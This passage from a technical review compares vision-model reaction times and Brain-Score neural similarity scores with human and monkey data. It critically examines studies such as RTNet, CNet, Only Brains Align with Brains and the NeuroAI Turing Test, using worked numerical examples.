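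*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) applies a transformer's own final classifier to the classification token after every layer, which requires no training. The study compares the resulting sequence of answers with people's accuracy and reaction times on the distorted images from model-vs-human. Human reaction times therefore already exist for images that Brain-Score uses only to compare choices. The final classifier may miss useful information about an object in an early layer, because training encourages these transformers to produce the right answer at the end, with less pressure to build it up gradually in a form the classifier can read.

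*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) uses a similar idea for a task in which people pick the odd one out among views of three-dimensional objects. The model, VGGT, is a 24-layer transformer. Its "solution layer" is the first layer at which the correct answer appears and remains through all later layers. The solution layer correlated with human reaction time at 0.80, and each additional layer corresponded to about 31 ms more reaction time.

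That correlation is high partly because it compares average times for groups of trials, which removes most of the differences between individual trials. When the researchers controlled for the model's confidence, the correlation was 0.16, still far from chance, so the depth at which an answer settles contains some information about human times that confidence doesn't. But a model couldn't use the solution layer as a stopping rule, because finding it requires the correct answer and the output of every later layer, and the model would have neither when it needed to respond.

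A vision model's features can also be used to predict human reaction times without simulating a process that unfolds over time. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) used 1,020 trials of an object-grouping task to train a small two-layer network to predict reaction times from the features of various vision models. The best predictions came from DINOv3 ViT-B, a transformer trained on unlabeled images. They reproduced people's faster responses when two points lay on the same object, and the effect of the distance between the points. This is good evidence that the features contain information about what makes a trial slow for people. It doesn't show how a model would take longer over that trial, because the added network computes each predicted time in a single pass.

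Some transformers vary their computation from image to image, but only because their designers built them to. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) describes one that determines how many places in an image to fixate, and processes more tokens when it makes more fixations. The paper presents the resemblance to reaction time as an analogy and reports no comparison with human reaction times. It also sorts images into easy, medium and hard by the number of fixations, so the "hard" images needed more by definition.

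RTNet's method is harder to transfer to an existing model. In early versions, Rafiei and colleagues trained an ordinary feedforward network and then added the same amount of noise to every weight. This was too little for some weights and too much for others, and accumulating evidence over repeated passes often did not improve accuracy. The only way they know to give each weight a suitable amount of noise is to train a Bayesian network, so the owner of a high-ranking model would have to retrain it to use RTNet's method.

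## Testing a model's times against human times

Two studies have each compared several of these models with people on a shared task, but they ranked different models best. Rafiei and colleagues let people answer in their own time, and found that the recurrent BLNet predicted their reaction times much better than the cascaded CNet. In *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025) made people answer when they heard a beep. In that study, CNet did best and a recurrent network of the same kind as BLNet did worst.

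### Letting people answer when they are ready

In the digit experiment by Rafiei and colleagues, 60 people completed 960 trials each. On each trial, a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 appeared for 300 ms under visual noise. People pressed one of eight keys, with a finger resting on each, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Neither response had a deadline. Half of the images had light noise and half heavy noise, and the instructions stressed speed in some blocks and accuracy in others. This made four conditions of 120 images each, and everyone saw every image twice.

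To stand in for the 60 people, the researchers trained 60 copies of each of four models from different random starting points. They adjusted the image noise and the stopping thresholds until each model was about as accurate as people in each condition. They then checked for six "signatures" of human decisions, which earlier research had established mostly with simple two-choice tasks:

| Signature | People | RTNet | BLNet | CNet | MSDNet |
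|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes when an image is repeated | 36% of images | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faster but less accurate under time pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slower on harder images (people or copies) | 60 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Long tail of slow responses, which changes with the condition as in people | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
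| Slower when wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, faster |
| More confident when right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

RTNet was the only model to pass all six tests, but some of them are easy to pass. The other three models are deterministic, so they were bound to fail the first test, as Rafiei and colleagues acknowledge. Time pressure had a tiny effect on accuracy. It lowered RTNet's accuracy by about one percentage point, and in people the effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043).

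The tests of difficulty and of slow responses are more informative. Nearly every copy of RTNet and BLNet took longer on the noisier digits, while most copies of CNet did not. BLNet's times often fell into two clusters, with a tail of fast responses instead of slow ones.

The result for the slow tail is also odd. Rafiei and colleagues list a tail that grows with difficulty as the established human pattern, yet their own participants had a more pronounced tail on easy images. RTNet did too, so it matched these participants but not the established pattern.

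In follow-up work on the digit task, Shekhar and colleagues found that RTNet's confidence did not match people's. People were about equally confident whether the instructions stressed speed (3.31 on average) or accuracy (3.33). With the best of the seven confidence rules, RTNet's confidence rose from 3.16 in the speed condition to 3.58 in the accuracy condition, and the other six rules also predicted a rise. Earlier studies had usually found such a rise in people, so the participants in this study may have been unusual.

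### Predicting the time for each image

Psychologists have long had decision models that show all these signatures, but those models can't take an image as input. They can predict that noisy digits will take longer, but not which particular 4 will. Rafiei and colleagues therefore also tested the models image by image. For each person, they correlated the times across images with the average times from a model's 60 copies. They then divided by a noise ceiling, which was the average correlation between one person's times and the average of the other 59 people's. They did the same for accuracy and confidence:

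| Share of the noise ceiling | Reaction time | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet | 79.6% | 62.5% | 64.8% |
| BLNet | 64.4% | 0% | 54.1% |
| MSDNet | 50% | 16.1% | 51.3% |
| CNet | 20.3% | 16.1% | 40.5% |

RTNet accounts for about 63% of the explainable variance in reaction times, BLNet for 41%, MSDNet for 25% and CNet for 4%. The accuracy results need some caution because the statistics printed for CNet and MSDNet are identical to the last decimal in three separate analyses, which looks like a copying error.

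The ceiling should be only slightly too low, because the average includes 59 other people. A larger problem is that these correlations combine all four conditions. Suppose people take 700 ms on average over easy images and 900 ms over hard ones, with a standard deviation of 100 ms within each set. A model averages 4 steps on the easy images and 8 on the hard ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each set, and its times within each set are unrelated to people's. Its correlation with people across all the images would still be 0.50, only because it is slower on the hard set.

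Rafiei and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the analysis within each condition. In all four conditions, RTNet, BLNet and MSDNet still predicted reaction times better than chance, and RTNet did significantly better than each of the other models. CNet's correlations were zero or negative in three of the four conditions, so most of its 20.3% probably reflects differences between conditions rather than between images.

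### Did RTNet beat every person?

Rafiei and colleagues also report that RTNet predicted the group's reaction times better than any individual participant did. They compared each person's times with the average of everyone else's, and did the same for RTNet. But RTNet's times were averaged over 60 copies of the model, which removes most of the random variation. Each person's times came from only two trials per image, so a moment's inattention can distort them.

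An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the pattern of times that all people share has a variance of 1 across images, and each person's own noise has a variance of 3. The correlation between one person and the average of 59 others would be

1 / √[(1 + 3)(1 + 3/59)] = 0.49

Now take a model whose underlying times have a correlation of 0.70 with the shared pattern, and whose copies are each as noisy as a person. For the average of m copies, the correlation with the group would be

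0.70 / √[(1 + 3/m)(1 + 3/59)]

The correlation is 0.34 for a single copy of the model and 0.67 for the average of 60 copies. The same model scores below a typical person in the first case and well above one in the second, although it accounts for only about half of the variance in the shared pattern (0.70²). Averaging helps people just as much. In this example, the average of 30 people would correlate at 0.91 with the average of another 30.

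A fair comparison would be between one copy of the model and one person, or between the averaged model and the average of half the group. BLNet's results also suggest that beating an individual is easy. On average, it predicted the group's reaction times better than individual people did, even though it was useless at predicting which images they got wrong. Still, running RTNet 60 times would be a better way to estimate how long people take to identify a new digit than testing one volunteer twice.

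### Making people answer at a beep

Subramanian and colleagues recruited 148 people online to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and truck. Each photograph stayed on the screen until the person responded. A beep sounded 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms after the photograph appeared, and the person had to click one of 16 buttons at that moment. The delay stayed the same throughout each block of 210 trials so people could get used to it. One group of 58 saw colour and grey photographs, another of 45 saw grey ones with added noise, and a third of 45 saw blurred ones.

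When people choose when to answer, they take longer over hard images, so their slow responses can be less accurate than their fast ones even though extra time helps. Having them answer at the beep gives easy and hard images the same time. Accuracy rose from near chance (6.25%) at the shortest delay to as much as 75%. On average, people answered within 100 ms of the beep at every delay except 500 ms, which was too short for the task.

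The researchers trained five networks on the 16 categories: MSDNet, a recurrent network based on BLNet, two versions of CNet, and SCAN, another early-exit network. Each network gave an answer for every image at each of five time steps, so none needed a stopping rule. The researchers compared the first answer with people's answers at 500 ms, the second with those at 900 ms, and so on.

They used three measures. The first, curve-fit error, is the typical gap between a network's accuracy and a person's at the five times:

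error = √[(1/5) × Σₜ (network accuracyₜ − human accuracyₜ)²]

Both accuracies are shares of what people achieve without time pressure. Here are two invented networks:

| | 500 ms | 900 ms | 1,100 ms | 1,300 ms | 1,500 ms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Gradual network | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Early network | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

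Both end up close to people, but the early network has a large error because its first answers are already good.

For category-wise correlation, the researchers calculated accuracy for each of the 16 categories at each of the five times, then took the rank correlation between a network's 80 values and each person's. The third measure, steepness, describes how sharply accuracy changes with time, based on a smooth curve fitted to the five points.

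Both versions of CNet had low curve-fit errors, and they were the only networks with a category-wise correlation above 0.5. MSDNet and the recurrent network fitted the human curves worst, and SCAN did well only on noisy images. Making SCAN and MSDNet larger or smaller hardly changed their errors. CNet's curves were also the closest to people's in steepness. The most striking human result was that steepness stayed almost the same however much noise or blur the researchers added, and no network reproduced this. CNet also did poorly on degraded images, where its best accuracy fell to as little as 20% of people's untimed accuracy, while people's best under time pressure never fell below 40%.

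The three measures are not fully independent. Human accuracy rises with time in nearly every category, so a network whose accuracy also rises will get a positive category-wise correlation, even if the categories it does worst on are quite different from the ones humans do worst on. Combining easy and hard digits causes the same problem. A nearly flat accuracy curve doesn't raise the correlation in this way. CNet's success on the first two measures may therefore largely reflect the single fact that its accuracy rises gradually.

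### Why the order of CNet and the recurrent network reverses

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked different questions. Rafiei and colleagues asked which images take people longer. Subramanian and colleagues asked how accurate people are after a given time, and all three of their measures are about accuracy. On accuracy, the digit study puts the two networks in the same order as the beep study, with CNet at 16.1% of the noise ceiling and BLNet at 0%. BLNet comes out ahead on reaction times and confidence, and the beep study compared neither. (The agreement on accuracy is less certain if the copying error affected CNet's figure.)

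Several differences between the studies could contribute to the reversal.

With free timing, where people choose when to respond, a model needs a stopping rule, and a poor rule can make a good network score badly. CNet's accuracy could improve from step to step much as people's does, while its confidence crosses the threshold at the wrong moments for individual images. Recurrent networks have done reasonably well in other studies with free timing, including the animacy task of Spoerer and colleagues and three of the tasks used by Goetschalckx and colleagues. Those studies used varied images, so BLNet's good result is probably not limited to digits, but they did not test CNet.

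Unlike the other networks, CNet learns with a temporal-difference loss, which trains each early answer towards a blend of the later ones and so penalizes early errors less. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that this is why CNet's accuracy rises gradually. Their second version of CNet fits that explanation, since it keeps the loss but drops the parallel cascade, and it did about as well as the first. But Rafiei and colleagues trained CNet with the same kind of loss, so the loss alone can't explain the reversal. It may help a network match an accuracy curve without making its times for individual images more human-like.

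CNet gives its first answer when only its first block has received complete input. The recurrent network gives its first answer after a full sweep through every layer, so it starts as a complete feedforward network and has less room to improve. People were near chance at 500 ms, and this difference in starting points alone could give the recurrent network a large curve-fit error. Taking some earlier answers from partway through the first sweep could probably reduce that error. The recurrent network also had eight steps in the digit study and five in the beep study.

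Sorting photographs into 16 categories is much harder than naming one of eight digits, and a photograph can be slow to recognise for reasons that don't apply to digits, such as clutter or an unusual viewpoint. The measures also differ, since a correlation depends only on the pattern across images, while curve-fit error depends on the level of accuracy at each step.

To separate these causes, researchers could have the same people respond to digits and photographs, sometimes freely and sometimes at a beep. They would train CNet and the recurrent network with and without the temporal-difference loss, and apply every measure to every combination that allows it. If timing is responsible, CNet should do better when people respond at a beep and the recurrent network should do better when they respond freely, whether the images are digits or photographs. If the loss is responsible for CNet's lead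 with beeps, the recurrent network should catch up when trained with it. If the task is responsible, which model does better should depend on the images and not on the timing.

Some of this work needs no new participants, since both groups have published their data. A researcher could retrain the recurrent network with CNet's loss and score it on the existing beep data. The researcher could also score RTNet on those data, using whichever answer is ahead after a fixed number of passes. That would show whether the best model of free responses also works for responses made to a deadline.

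### Decisions that can change the result

Anyone who tests a model's reaction times has to decide how its steps relate to milliseconds. To predict actual times, the usual choice is a straight line:

RT = a + b × steps

Here b is the time per step, and a is the time taken by everything the model leaves out. Subramanian and colleagues put the delay in the retina at about 70 ms, and the time to plan and carry out a key press at several hundred. Suppose people take 560 ms over an image that a model solves in 3 steps, and 680 ms over one that takes it 5 steps. Then b is 60 ms and a is 380 ms. Without a, the model would predict that people take 67% longer over the second image, when they actually take 21% longer. But a line with two adjustable numbers can match any two average times exactly, so the fit tests the model only when there are three or more conditions.

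Most of a human reaction time can be spent on processes outside the model. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, people took an average of 3.24 seconds in the fastest group of trials and 4.24 seconds in the slowest. At the fitted rate of 31 ms per layer, all 24 layers of the transformer would account for only about 0.74 seconds.

The mapping that Subramanian and colleagues describe as linear is not quite linear, because the first two beeps are 400 ms apart and later beeps are 200 ms apart, while each network advances by one step each time. The networks' steps also differ in how much computation they take. The correlation between step number and the number of arithmetic operations was 0.96 for CNet but only about 0.7 for SCAN and MSDNet. Plotting those two networks against operations could change the shape of their curves.

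The tester must also decide whether to match accuracy first. Subramanian and colleagues gave networks and people the same images, so a network that performs poorly on noisy images gets a large error even if its accuracy improves with time in a human-like way. Rafiei and colleagues avoided this by changing the noise for each model, but then the models were no longer tested on the same images as people or each other. The heavy noise was 1.3 times as strong as the light noise for CNet, 1.6 times for MSDNet, 2.0 times for RTNet and 2.2 times for BLNet. The number of copies of each model that slowed down on the noisier images rose in the same order, from 23 for CNet to 36, 58 and 59. With four models this could be a coincidence, but CNet's times may have differed little between easy and hard images partly because the images differed less.

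How images are assigned to conditions can also skew the results. In the digit study, each image appeared in only one condition. On easy digits, BLNet was about five percentage points more accurate under speed instructions than under accuracy instructions, the opposite of the human result. BLNet could not recognise a handful of digits at all, and more of these were in the accuracy condition by chance, which caused the reversal. When Rafiei and colleagues left out ten images to test BLNet for the signatures, the expected pattern appeared. Rotating images between conditions across participants would have prevented the problem.

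Finally, every reaction time includes the time it takes to move. In the digit study, people kept a finger on each key so that they didn't have to look down. But they presumably pressed 1 and 8 with their little fingers, and if those are slower, everyone will take longer to respond to 1s and 8s for reasons unrelated to vision. That would raise the noise ceiling for reaction times, since people would agree with each other about something the model can't predict. In the beep study, people began each trial by clicking on the centre of the screen, so the mouse always started from the same place. Subramanian and colleagues also measured how long people took to click a category's button when shown its name instead of a photograph. The times were about equal for all 16 categories. Researchers who use free timing could run the same check and subtract each button's average time from the reaction times.

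### Do neural scores predict the fit to reaction times?

Neither study tested the models that score highest on Brain-Score. Rafiei and colleagues built RTNet and MSDNet on AlexNet, and CNet on ResNet-18, and trained all three on digits. AlexNet and ResNet-18 are small and old by current standards. Subramanian and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on 16 categories. Any neural scores for the original networks wouldn't carry over to these versions. The results are therefore little evidence about whether a model that predicts the ventral stream well will also have human-like reaction times once someone gives it a way to produce them.

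No published study seems to have tested this across many models. The closest is *Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship for Human Scene Categorization*, in which Karapetian, Boyanova and colleagues (2023) compared two neural networks against both human brain recordings and reaction times. Thirty people had their EEG recorded while judging whether each of 60 scenes was natural or man-made. The networks were BLNet and a feedforward network with the same number of weights.

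BLNet's internal activity resembled the EEG recordings more closely than the feedforward network's did at many moments during the trial. Both networks' reaction times correlated with people's, and BLNet's did so somewhat more strongly, with a correlation of 0.25 over all scenes. Its advantage was statistically significant only for man-made scenes, where its correlation was 0.31.

But with only two networks, any other difference between them could explain the result, and accuracy is an obvious candidate. The feedforward network classified only 63% of man-made scenes correctly, when guessing would give 50%, while BLNet got 97% right. A network that can barely do a task is unlikely to take longer on the same images that people do, whatever its neural score. Matching the networks' accuracy first, as Rafiei and colleagues did, would have made the comparison more informative.

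Karapetian and colleagues also measured how well the brain recordings predicted reaction times. For each time point, they trained a classifier to separate natural from man-made scenes using EEG activity, and recorded how far each scene lay from the classifier's boundary. People responded faster to scenes farther from the boundary, but this relationship appeared only in activity from about 100 to 200 ms after the image appeared, and the correlation was never stronger than −0.22. EEG is noisy, so the true relationship is probably stronger. But if visual activity predicts reaction times only loosely, a model could reproduce that activity closely and still depend on its decision stage for most of its fit to reaction times.

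*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) gives another reason not to assume that a model's neural score predicts how well its reaction times match people's. In the flanker task, people respond to a central target and ignore the items beside it. Conflicting items make them slower and less accurate. Across 75 models, the overlap between a network's internal representations of the target and of the flankers was related to how much conflict reduced its accuracy, but was not significantly related, in any layer, to how much conflict slowed it down. This overlap is not a neural score, but the result shows that a property of a network's representations can predict its errors without predicting its response times.

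In a direct test, researchers would add the same accumulator to many models that already have neural scores, match the models' accuracy, and check whether those with higher neural scores predict human reaction times better. They would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between neural score and fit to reaction times, and more if many of the models were close variants of each other.

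## Can a neural score tell one model from another?

If one model has an IT score of 0.46 and another has 0.44, the gap may have causes other than the first model being more like the brain. It could be due to chance, since other animals or other images would give slightly different scores. It could be due to the metric, since regression and RSA sometimes rank the same two models in opposite orders. It could also be due to which weights training happened to reach, since many different sets of weights would let a network do its task equally well.

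Neural scores usually differ little between models. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran 15 networks through Brain-Score, from AlexNet to large vision transformers. The IT scores had a standard deviation of only 0.016, so two networks picked at random would typically differ by about 0.02. The V2 and V4 scores were almost as close together. V1 was the only area where some networks clearly scored higher than the rest, and the designers of those three networks had built in known properties of V1.

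### Ties at the top

*Only Brains Align with Brains* compares 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched three-second videos. Some name objects in photographs, and some match images with captions. Another 26 models share one architecture but learned different tasks, such as estimating depth or restoring colour. The researchers scored every model on 19 regions of visual cortex, by regression and by RSA. They chose the best layer for each region using about 1,000 videos and tested it on 102 others.

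V-JEPA 2, a family of transformers trained on video without labels, had the best overall scores on both metrics. The other leading models included VGGT, the transformer from the study of three-dimensional shape, and two versions of CLIP, one of which is not a transformer. These models were trained on different data and for different purposes.

The researchers used a resampling method called the bootstrap to decide which differences between models to take seriously. They drew ten people at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed, and averaged the best model's scores for that group. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the averages as an interval. Any model whose average falls inside that interval counts as "effectively equivalent" to the best. For example, if the best model averages 0.20 with an interval from 0.17 to 0.23, a model at 0.18 ties with it, but a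 model at 0.16 does not. Most regions had several models tied for first place under this rule.

The rule is a rough guide rather than a formal test, and it could err in either direction. All the models were compared with the same ten people, so one model could beat another by 0.01 for every person, a small but consistent lead that the rule would ignore. The rule could also treat a chance difference as real, because the interval reflects only the choice of people and would be wider if it also allowed for the choice of videos.

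Changing the metric can reverse the ranking of two models. In V1, the video model TimeSformer scored 0.15 by RSA, ahead of the image classifier ConvNeXt-Large at 0.12. By regression, TimeSformer scored 0.07, half of ConvNeXt-Large's 0.14.

The metric also affects how brain-like the models appear. The researchers used 50 pairs of people to measure how well one person's brain activity predicted another's, and took this as a reference. With regression, the best models matched or passed the reference in most regions. In V1, the top score was 110% of the reference with regression but only 57% with RSA.

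The reference is a low bar. The best model's regression explained only 17% of the variance in V1 activity, and one person's activity explained slightly less of another's. Models also have an advantage over a single person as predictors, because brain recordings contain measurement noise and model activations don't. RTNet had a similar advantage over individual people when Rafiei and colleagues averaged 60 copies of it. *Only Brains Align with Brains* also gives a substantially higher reference, which removes much of the noise by averaging the nine other people. The researchers suggest that this may be a more meaningful target.

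### How far one network's score can move

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) tested how much chance differences in training could affect the IT score. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, they altered the weights of trained networks while keeping the outputs nearly fixed, then measured how much the score changed.

The method works because a network's outputs are far more sensitive to some changes in the weights than to others. For a small change δ in the weights,

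L ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where L is half the average squared difference between the new outputs and the old ones, and H is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. In a direction where the curvature of L is 100, a step of 0.1 gives L = ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. In a direction where it is 0.001, the same step gives 0.000005. Trained networks have a great many of these flat directions.

Huang and colleagues take a small step along flat directions that improve the prediction of IT activity, then use a few steps of ordinary training to undo any drift in the outputs. They recalculate the flat directions and repeat. To make the prediction worse, they step in the opposite direction.

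They steered the top model in Brain-Score's neural ranking, a vision transformer with 86 million weights. Its normalised correlation on MajajHong2015 ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, while its first choice of category stayed the same for at least 94% of images. That range of 0.101 is wider than the range across seven different architectures scored in the same way, which was about 0.075.

But those scores came from the same images and recording sites used to steer the network, so some of the range must be due to tailoring the network to those data. On images and sites not used for steering, the range was 0.039, about half the spread across architectures. A smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, scored from 0.546 to 0.627 on unseen images.

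The 0.039 is the better guide for judging a claim about the leading model. A lead of 0.03 on this benchmark is weak evidence that the winner has a more brain-like architecture or learned a more brain-like task, because one network's score can change by that much while its architecture and nearly all its answers stay the same. The 0.039 is not an error bar, though, because Huang and colleagues searched deliberately for high and low scores, and ordinary training would probably land somewhere in between. They did not report IT scores for repeated training runs of the same network, which would directly measure how much the score depends on chance.

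The effect on the overall ranking would also be much smaller. The scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly moved. If Brain-Score had ten equally weighted IT benchmarks, a change of 0.1 on one of them would shift a model's overall score by about 0.001.

The problem remains when a score compares geometry instead of fitting a regression. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues adjusted the weights of ViT-S/16 to make it as unlike the original as possible according to centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%. Yet CKA rated the altered network as less similar to the original than each of seven independently trained models, and even less similar than an untrained network.

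The altered network still made largely the same mistakes as the original, with an error consistency of about 0.8. Damage alone doesn't explain the internal change, because when the researchers added random noise to the weights until accuracy fell by the same amount, the CKA stayed above 0.98. They also made ViT-S/16's representations more like those of a larger transformer, raising the average CKA between the two from 0.78 to 0.96 while 96% of its answers stayed the same on the images used to constrain it. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically but differ a great deal inside, so a good behavioural score can't replace a neural one.

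### Would the true model come first?

A good metric should give the highest score to the true model if that model is among the candidates. Researchers can test this with a procedure called model recovery, which uses a network in place of the brain because nobody knows the brain's true model. They record the network's activity, score every candidate against it, and see whether the matching candidate scores highest.

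Han and colleagues did this with six networks: AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18, CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which combines information from different image patches without attention. They used each network in turn as the stand-in, showed it the kind of pictures used in MajajHong2015, sampled 3,000 units from a layer, and used regression to predict those units' responses from each candidate. The matching candidate had the same architecture and training images as the stand-in but different starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy.

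The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a different one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case, the recurrent CORnet-S scored highest when the feedforward ResNet18 was standing in for the brain. A researcher with only those scores would have concluded that the "brain" had recurrent connections when it had none.

This weakens one argument for recurrence in the ventral stream, namely that recurrent networks predict its activity better. The delays that Kar et al. measured in IT recordings are separate evidence, because they don't depend on which model fits best.

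With CKA, the right architecture scored highest in every case, although some of the wrong ones scored almost as high. This result depended on having the right architecture among the candidates, which is unlikely with a real brain. So Han and colleagues also tried to identify only the stand-in's family. They compared each stand-in with 12 convolutional networks, which apply filters to small patches of the image, and 14 transformers, none of which had the same architecture as the stand-in. Across three stand-ins, the two families' scores did not differ significantly for 15 layers with CKA and 10 layers with regression.

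Conditions were much better than in a real experiment, because the stand-ins had no noise and the 3,000 units far outnumbered the 168 IT sites in MajajHong2015. CKA separated the networks better still when the researchers included every unit. Natural photographs separated the networks better than the textures and noise patterns that Brain-Score was using for V1 and V2, even for early layers.

Han and colleagues also noticed that AlexNet predicted the monkey brain recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet with different starting weights. The comparison is rough, because Brain-Score corrects its scores for noise in the recordings. But if it holds, we may not be able to learn much more about architecture from regression scores.

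Fitting causes a similar problem with behaviour. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used a dataset called THINGS, in which people see three photographs and pick the odd one out. For each of 20 vision models, they used about 4.5 million human choices to find the linear transformation of its features that best predicted what people chose. The probability of picking photograph a from a, b and c is

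P(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

where S is the similarity of two photographs after the transformation and T controls how random the choices are. Suppose a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 2, each has a similarity of 0.5 to a spoon, and T is 1. The model then picks the spoon on 69% of trials. Avitan and Golan set T for each model so that its choices varied about as much as people's do.

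The researchers then used each of the 20 models in turn to generate artificial choices, and fitted all 20 to those choices from scratch. The model that had generated the choices should have predicted them best, but with a few thousand trials it came first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With 100,000 trials it still came first less than half the time, and with 4.2 million the figure levelled off below 80%. Giving every model the same number of features didn't help. With ten more models added, the researchers could not reliably tell whether the source had learned from labels, from captions or from images alone, and were right 73.7% of the time with the largest dataset.

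The mistakes often favoured CLIP's ResNet-50, which came first on choices that another model had generated. Fitting to human data had pulled all 20 models towards the same human-like pattern of similarities. The models that changed most were the hardest to recover, presumably because they had lost most of what set them apart. CLIP's ResNet-50 changed less because it had started close to the human pattern. It is also among the leaders in *Only Brains Align with Brains*. Its high scores there may be deserved, but the simulations show that a model can come first on data that another model produced.

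Avitan and Golan found that leaving out the transformation made the true source easier to identify but made the models worse at predicting people. Brain-Score's neural benchmarks also fit weights to the data they predict, so they may involve the same trade-off. Avitan and Golan caution that their simulations don't show how large the trade-off is for neural data. Error consistency avoids this particular problem because it compares a model's answers directly with people's.

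Both studies recommend better images as well as more data. If two models make nearly the same predictions for every picture in an experiment, repeating those pictures will do little to distinguish the models. Researchers could instead search for pictures on which the models' predictions differ and show those to people or animals.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A ranking shows which model scores highest, but not whether any model is good enough. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose requiring a model to be as close to each brain as brains are to each other. Researchers choose a metric and measure the distance between every pair of animals or people, then between the model and each of them. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's are not systematically larger.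 Each metric gives a separate test, and a complete model of the brain would have to pass on behaviour as well as neural activity.

Comparing a model's score with the agreement between animals can show when a benchmark has stopped being useful. On the recordings behind MajajHong2015, a feedforward network based on ResNet-18 came so close to the agreement between monkeys that Feather and colleagues call the benchmark "reasonably saturated" and recommend using others. A model can come this close and still score well below the noise ceiling, because the ceiling includes quirks of one monkey's brain that can't be predicted from another monkey's brain either. In dorsomedial frontal cortex, the best models still fall far short of the agreement between animals.

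A model passes partly because a test finds no difference, which is more likely with few animals. MajajHong2015 has only two monkeys, which gives at most two distances between monkeys, one in each direction, and two between the model and a monkey. With two values on each side, a rank-sum test can't produce a one-sided p-value below 1/6, so it can never reject a model at the usual threshold of 0.05. The verdict would depend entirely on whether the model's distances looked systematically larger.

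Feather and colleagues accept that their test can be too lenient, but attribute this to poor datasets. They propose checking whether agreement between animals is still rising with more neurons, images and repetitions, and collecting more data if it is. They add that a model may legitimately score above the reference by capturing what brains have in common better than any single brain does.

They also consider the objection that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They reply that neural scores have tended to level off or even fall as models have become more capable, which suggests that nobody has found an easy way to inflate them. Huang and colleagues' results weaken that reply. Their steered transformer had a higher IT score than every trained model in the comparison, although steering had not made it better at its task. A developer could probably raise a model's score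 in the same way, even if much of the gain disappeared on new images and sites.

### Comparing relations between regions

The NeuroAI Turing Test does not distinguish between models that pass it equally well, so *Only Brains Align with Brains* adds a cross-region test. Activity in one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, their V2 somewhat less well, and distant regions worse still. A model layer that represents V1 should show the same pattern.

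The researchers record how well the layer matches each of the 19 regions and correlate this list with the corresponding list for a human brain. An invented example with four regions shows how the test separates models that tie on V1:

| Predictor | V1 | V2 | V4 | IPS1 (parietal) | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
| Model A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Above 0.99 |
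| Model B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Both models score 0.55 on V1. Model B's layer matches every other region about as well, so there is little reason to think of it as a model of V1 in particular.

The human patterns are stable enough to serve as a standard. By RSA, the average correlation between one person's pattern and other people's was 0.91 for V1 and at least 0.68 for every region. The researchers also compared the patterns with maps of nerve fibres from 1,065 other people. The patterns resembled the maps more than chance would predict in only six of the 19 regions, including V1, V2 and V3, so the anatomical support is partial.

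No model reproduced the patterns as well as another human brain did, and the V-JEPA models did badly in most regions despite their high scores. The V-JEPA layers that predicted V1 in a regression also predicted higher areas about as well. Features in the brain become more complex from V1 onwards, so a good model of V1 should not predict higher areas equally well. The layers probably contain a mixture of simple and complex features, and a regression can use whichever ones suit the region.

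The correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so a model with low scores could still have the right pattern. The researchers therefore require a model to tie for first place on both the ordinary score and the cross-region test. In most regions, this requirement removed most of the models that had tied for first on the ordinary score.

### Which parts of the response a model predicts

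Two models can also predict a brain region's activity equally well on average while capturing different parts of it. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, using fMRI data from eight people who each saw the same 515 photographs at least three times.

They first looked for patterns of activity that recur reliably. They split the repetitions in half, predicted one half from the other, and kept track of which patterns, or dimensions, they could predict across many such splits. Each dimension has a weight that reflects how reliably it recurs. The researchers then predicted the same person's activity from a model and measured how much of each dimension the predictions covered, from 0 to 1:

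coverage = Σⱼ ωⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ ωⱼ

Here ωⱼ is the weight of dimension j and cⱼ is how much of it the predictions cover. Suppose three dimensions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that covers 0.90, 0.50 and 0.20 of them has a total coverage of 0.71, and one that covers 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 has a total of 0.91.

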